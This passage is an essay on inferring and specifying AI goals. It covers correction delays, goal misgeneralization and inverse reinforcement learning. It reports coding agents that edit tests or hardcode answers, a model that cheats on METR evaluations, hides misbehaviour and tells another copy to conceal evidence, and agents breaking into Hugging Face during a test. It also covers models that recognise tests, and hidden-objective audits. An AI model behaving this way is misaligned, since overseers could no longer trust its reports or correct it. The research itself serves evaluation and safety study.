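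*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates specification failures, in which people ask for the wrong thing, from generalization failures, in which they ask for the right thing but the system learns to pursue something else. The bottle factory is a specification failure. Wiener's phrase about the purpose "put into the machine" presupposes that the machine ends up with the purpose people gave it, as a thermostat does when someone sets it.

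### Correcting too late

A small equation makes Wiener's argument about speed more exact. Suppose that at every step an overseer removes a fraction g of the error that she saw d steps ago:

next error = present error − g × (error d steps ago).

With no delay and g = 1, an error of 4 disappears in one step. With a delay of one step, the same correction gives

4, 4, 0, −4, −4, 0, 4, 4

and so on for ever. When the error reaches 0, the overseer is still responding to the earlier 4 and pushes it to −4.

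Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0*, states the exact condition, which earlier mathematicians had proved. The error dies away from every starting point if and only if g is greater than 0 and less than

2 cos(dπ / (2d + 1)).

| Delay d, in steps | g must be less than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.016 |

A correction of g = 0.5 is therefore stable with a delay of two steps but unstable with a delay of ten. If the error has been 4 for some time, the overseer with the ten-step delay subtracts 2 eleven times before she sees any improvement, and by then the error is −18.

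For long delays the limit is close to π/(2d + 1). If a machine takes twice as many steps before its overseer sees the result, she must roughly halve the strength of each correction. In *At Stability's Edge*, Giladi, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2019) derived the same limit for neural networks trained by many computers together, where each computer's adjustments arrive late. They continued training an already trained image-recognition network with added delays, and looked for the largest step size that did not drive it away from its solution. That step size shrank in inverse proportion to the delay, as the formula predicts, even though the network is not linear. They also derived a similar relation for delays that vary at random.

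The overseer could do better than she does in the equation. She could apply one full correction and then wait to see its effect. In this model, that removes a constant error however long the delay. But waiting helps only if nothing else goes wrong in the meantime, so in practice she needs to be able to pause the machine.

In other respects the equation understates the problem. It keeps the error constant between corrections, but the stock of bottles grows every day. An overshoot to −18 takes only time to correct, whereas a car that has hit a wall stays damaged. The delay may also be longer than it looks. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* defines "control lag" as the number of steps between the detection of an anomaly and the arrival of a corrective signal, but d also includes all the steps before anyone detects the anomaly. If the sensor measures only the goal the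 machine was given, nobody may detect anything, because every reading looks right.

### Passing the tests

Computer programming is a good place to study this problem because the measured goal is explicit. A coding agent usually counts as successful when its program passes a set of tests. *TestJack* (2026) treats the tests and the request as two sets of required behaviours. The tests check only some of the requested behaviours, so passing them guarantees only that those are correct. If a user asks for a program that sorts any list, and the tests contain three lists, a program that just stores the three sorted answers will pass. To expose it, an auditor has to find another test that follows from the request but that the program fails.

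*SpecBench* (2026) uses 30 programming tasks to measure the gap between agents' scores on visible tests and their scores on hidden tests, which require nothing beyond the specification. According to the paper, a small gap does not prove a program correct, because the hidden tests are limited too. A large gap is also ambiguous, since an honest mistake that the visible tests miss would also produce one.

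Zhong and colleagues avoided much of this ambiguity in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They took programming tasks from two established collections, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In one version, a single test expects a wrong answer, as if an addition program had to give 5 for 2 + 2. In the other, an added test contradicts an original one, so the program would have to give both 4 and 5 for the same sum. A program that follows the specification must fail at least one test, so an agent that passes them all has departed from the specification or interfered with the tests.

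According to *SpecGuard* (2026), the agents commonly changed the tests or wrote the expected answers into their programs instead of reporting that the task was inconsistent. An agent that meets a single odd test has some excuse, because a human programmer might also suspect that the written description was out of date, but this excuse does not apply when two tests contradict each other.

Samuel's reply does not fit such behaviour well. The users asked for working code, and no programmer wrote a rule for changing tests that get in the way. People did write the training procedure and choose the data, so one can still say that nothing came out that people had not put in. But this no longer means that the steps from the original instruction to the result follow "rules specified by the programmer", which was the part of his reply meant to reassure.

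Conflicts between tests and requests also arise outside experiments. *SpecGuard* reports 22 from recent software projects on GitHub. Its checking program applies Wiener's advice to check the purpose first by looking for conflicts before an agent starts work. It flagged nine of the 22, eight with a formal proof, and missed the other 13.

When an AI system exploits its tests, it also becomes hard to measure what the system can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. If a model completed most one-hour tasks,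 half of the ten-hour tasks and few longer ones, its horizon would be ten hours.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. METR's estimate depended on how it treated these attempts.

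| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. The usual rule may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks if it had not cheated. Leaving out the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The highest estimate is far longer than the tasks themselves and counts work the model did not do. The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the estimate varies by a factor of more than 20 depending on which goal METR scores it against.

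METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often the model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

METR also noted that the model had concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to instruct another copy to hide evidence. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, but said it might worry more about a later model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Unlike Wiener's patient with ataxia, who lacked signals from his limbs, an overseer who relies on an agent's reports does receive signals, but the agent can influence what they contain.

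## 2000–2026: Finding out what goal an AI system has

An overseer who cannot rely on an AI agent's own reports can still try to identify its goal by watching what it does. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed this method in 1943, but someone could usually check their answers, because the designers of a target-seeking torpedo knew what it was meant to hit. Answers about a trained network are harder to check, because the reward and the user's request are only clues to the goal it has learned.

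### Many rewards for one behaviour

Reinforcement learning searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much of a given reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from an observed policy to a reward that the policy would maximise. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards fit a given policy and found that there are usually a great many.

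Suppose a robot in a corridor of three squares always moves right, and a wall keeps it in the last square once it arrives. At each step it earns r₁, r₂ or r₃, depending on its square, and a reward counts half as much for every step of delay. The total value of starting in each square is then

V₁ = r₁ + r₂/2 + r₃/2

V₂ = r₂ + r₃

V₃ = 2r₃.

Moving right is the best policy if V₃ is at least V₂ and V₂ is at least V₁. Both inequalities hold whenever r₃ ≥ r₂ and r₁ ≤ (r₂ + r₃)/2, and very different goals can satisfy these conditions.

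| r₁, r₂, r₃ | Apparent goal |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | To be in the last square |
| −1, 0, 0 | To stay out of the first square |
| 1, 2, 3 | To be as far right as possible |
| 0, 0, 0 | None |

The last row fits any behaviour. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, every policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere, because all policies earn the same reward.

Ng and Russell favoured candidate rewards under which the observed policy beats its rivals by a wide margin. They also favoured small rewards, so that most squares get zero. These preferences rule out the empty answer, a reward of zero everywhere, but they come from the observer, and the robot's behaviour gives no evidence for them.

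An observer can learn more by changing the situation, as William Powers did with his rubber bands. If the robot can stand still, one that only has to avoid the first square may stop in the second, while one rewarded for the last square will go on. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that favour better actions but choose with some randomness. If such an agent pursues the same reward in sufficiently different environments, an observer can work out the reward from its choices, except for a constant added to every value. To do this, the observer must know how the agent turns rewards into choices.

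### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can conclude without that knowledge. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward into a policy. A perfect planner always finds the best action, while a human planner has biases and makes mistakes. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it. For the robot in the corridor, all of these pairs produce the observed policy.

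| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 1 in the last square | Picks the best action |
| −1 in the last square | Picks the worst action |
| Zero everywhere | Moves right whatever the reward |
| 1 for each move to the right | Takes the largest immediate reward |

Watching the robot in more environments does not reveal its goal, since a planner that always picks the worst action can do so in all of them. The ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the complete policy from the start, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

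When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a reward and a planner together. Any such program also yields the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy alone. The pairs in the last two rows of the table come close to that minimum, because one can build them directly from the policy. A sensible account that separates a person's values from her biases is likely to be longer. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so an account that gives her the opposite values is about as simple. Parts of this argument are informal, and it assumes a reasonable choice of programming language.

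Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can ignore the problem, because all the pairs predict the same actions. But people also use goals to decide how to help. Suppose a machine watches a chess beginner lose most of her games and then plays on her behalf. It will try to win if it infers that she wants to win but plays badly, and try to lose if it infers that she wants to lose and does so efficiently.

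People often agree when they judge one another's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that humans must share assumptions about goals and mistakes that they did not get from observation alone. Those assumptions may work well enough for judging people, but nobody has shown that they work for trained networks.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed that the ambiguity of rewards causes failures in practice. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points only for reaching a coin. The obstacles varied from level to level, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent that went for the coin would therefore have earned the same reward as one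 that just ran to the right.

The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its skill in the new levels but did not pursue the intended goal.

Counting coins would have hidden the failure. In a later experiment of the same kind, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the first figure would look like a partial success. But both agents collected coins that happened to be on their way, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

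The agent might still have learned at least two different goals, running right or running to the end wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept running right. This rules out the wall as the agent's goal, but the experiment was possible only because someone had thought of that explanation. Israel Scheffler argued in 1959 that several goals can fit the same behaviour, and the same problem arises with each new description of what the agent is doing.

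The problem was easy to fix once the researchers knew which two things to separate. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably, and randomizing it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and agents trained this way also found coins elsewhere.

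Sometimes even the designer may not have decided exactly what goal a system should have. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of the trials they counted. Whether it had learned the wrong goal depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, which nobody had to decide in order to set the reward.

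### Changing what an action does

Moving a coin changes where the reward is. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more general test, which changes the effects of the system's own actions. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so blocking the pipe is not its goal.

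The paper's main example is a mouse on ice between two squares, one of which holds cheese. The mouse aims left or right, and sometimes slips the opposite way. The table gives the example's probabilities, followed by two changes an experimenter could make.

| Chance of going where it aims | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it aims right | Chance of cheese if it aims left |
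|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had time to learn about the change, aims right in the first case and left in the other two. The experimenter can also test whether the mouse values the right-hand square for its own sake by making the cheese no longer depend on where the mouse ends up. A mouse that cares only about cheese then stops responding to changes in the ice.

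Kenton and colleagues prove that a series of such experiments correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals if the system learns of every change and responds to it in the best possible way, and if the experimenter can alter each relation in the system at will. These are strong assumptions, since a real system may fail to adapt only because it did not notice the change.

A thermostat fails the test because it would keep switching on the heater in a cold room even if someone had converted the heater into a cooler. Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat passes only together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the conversion. They judge most trained networks the same way, because the training process would have produced a different policy in a different world, but the finished policy no longer changes. Ashby's homeostat, which rewired itself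 after he reversed a connection, has a better claim to pass than a thermostat or a trained network.

Language-model agents fall between these cases, because they can respond to new text without retraining. If an agent reads in a manual that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, it may stop using the command.

### How well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use Dennett's intentional stance to define a numerical measure of how goal-directed a system is. They choose a candidate goal and work out the most random behaviour that would still achieve it to a given degree, which gives one prediction for each level of competence. They then measure how much better the best of these predicts the system's actions than the assumption that every action is equally likely.

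Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives "towards" a probability of 0.8, and the score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

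They tried the measure on a small grid world with a cliff and gusts of wind. When they enlarged the target from one square to a wider region, optimal policies scored lower for that target. Many ways of behaving achieve an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. But when the program could search for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed high. The policies always went to the nearest squares of the region, so a narrower goal predicted their behavior better than the goal they were optimal for.

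The measure depends heavily on what the observer counts as a possible goal. A policy with no randomness gets the highest possible score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring how far a language model aims at producing its own text would tell us little. A system may also score low because nobody measured the thing it was aiming at. In 2024, MacDermott and colleagues thought that studying a network's mechanisms might eventually avoid these problems, but that this research was still too young to replace behavioural tests.

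### Ability and effort in language models

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be fully pursuing the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) separated the two by testing each necessary skill separately. Suppose a model has to measure some blocks and then build the tallest tower it can. If separate tests show that it measures and plans well enough to reach 90% of the possible height, but it builds to only 60%, its measured skills do not explain the shortfall. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen et al., 2026) reports that this measure of goal-directedness differed from plain performance and carried over from task to task. Most of the models did not use their abilities fully.

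This method tests whether a model pursues a goal it was given, not whether it has other goals. A shortfall is also hard to interpret, because combining several skills may itself be a skill.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a newer test by Chiappetta and Mahari, who based their idea of intention on American case law and philosophy. Part of the test grades how stable a system's goal is. At level 0 the system only reacts, at level 1 it can restate a goal but is easily redirected, and at level 2 it keeps the goal within a single context. A low grade can be misleading, because an assistant that drops its task whenever the user asks may have a stable goal of doing what the user asks.

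Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on square grids with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time towards a marked square. On grids 7 squares wide, 97.3% of its steps were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

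When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and three quarters of its wrong steps led towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games. If so, habits that the instructions do not mention can interfere with the model's pursuit of the goal they set.

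### Tests that a model may recognise

All these experiments depend on a system behaving in a test as it would elsewhere. The mouse has no reason to behave differently for an experimenter, but Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goal might behave well when doing so serves that goal. To do this only in tests, it would have to tell them from ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could make this distinction far better than chance, although not as well as people.

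Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks of some kind, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will then misbehave in only 1% of tests. Running more of the same tests will make the 1% estimate more precise but no closer to 10%. Testers can try to make their tasks more realistic, but they have to know which details reveal that a task is a test. A model that recognises a test is not necessarily concealing anything, since it may behave as it always does.

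Records of what a system actually did avoid this problem, but the same record can fit several motives. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An independent inquiry published by METR in August concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

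An agent whose goal is to learn how it is being judged may behave differently next time from one whose goal is to find a shortcut. But either goal gives an agent a reason to break in, so an observer who saw only the break-in could not tell which goal the agent had. METR also examined the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another. These are further evidence, though an agent's written reasoning is itself an output and may leave out what produced the behaviour. In the coin experiment, the researchers could change the level so that the two candidate goals led to different actions, then run it again. Investigators of a past event cannot do this, so they can use behaviour to distinguish two goals only where those goals would have led to different actions in that event.

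### Plans inside a network

Researchers can also examine a network's internal organisation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Nobody had built a planning procedure into the network. The researchers trained simple programs called probes to read from the network's activity which way the player would later move across each square and which way it would push the boxes. The probes recovered routes that the player had not yet taken. The researchers could then make the network follow a different route by altering its activity to represent that route.

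The alteration is the important step because a probe can find information that a network holds but does not use. If changing the activity also changes the behaviour, that is evidence that the network uses the information. Even so, finding a plan does not establish what goal it serves. A plan to push a box onto a certain square is equally consistent with a network that pursues marked squares and one that pursues some other feature that marked squares always had in training. Likewise, the coin agent could have had a plan to run to the end of the level that researchers could read without learning its goal.

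Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with their language model. Their best probe correctly identified the contents of 75.7% of the squares on grids 11 wide, compared with 39.1% for a simpler probe. The best probe also placed the player and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers then checked the model's mistakes against the map recovered by the probe. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on that map.

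This suggests that some mistakes came from a blurred picture of the grid rather than a lack of purpose, but the evidence is weaker than the percentage makes it look. On any map, at least one of the four possible steps is right, and on an open grid often two are, so a random step will often be right even on a wrong map. In mazes without loops, the figure fell to 37.4%. Across grid sizes, the model's steps agreed with the real grid about 87% of the time but with the recovered map only 82.5%. If the map exactly matched the model's internal picture of the grid, one would expect the steps to fit the map better. Arghal and colleagues think the cause may be that they reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, agreement with the map rose above agreement with the real grid, but allowing more squares also makes it easier for a step to count as right.

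Arghal and colleagues also replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a run in which the player or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer, at the places where the probes had worked, had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it answered. Changing every layer where the model reads the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so they leave open whether the map they recovered causes the model's behaviour.

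The coin agent shows that an agent's internal estimates of reward can mislead someone trying to identify its goal. Besides the part that chose its moves, the agent had a critic, which estimated the reward still to come and guided the training. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate was highest just in front of the wall. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have expected it to stop there, but it ran straight through the wall.

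### An audit for a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could find a model's goal without knowing what to look for. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. They then gave the model to four teams. The three teams that could examine the model's internal numbers and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send messages and read the answers, did not.

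The result suggests that access to the system's internals helps, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the team without access would still have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The teams may also have differed in skill.

The comparison also does not isolate the value of understanding the network. The successful teams had its training data too, which they could search without understanding how the network worked. Past events can explain behaviour even when we cannot see what they changed inside, as with Ashby's cringing dog. A network's training history can be very informative, but the data may fit several goals, as the levels with the coin at the end did.

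Marks and colleagues knew which teams had succeeded because they had planted the objective themselves. An auditor of an ordinary model has no known answer to check against. The model may also have several partial goals, or habits like the attraction to useless keys, instead of a single objective.
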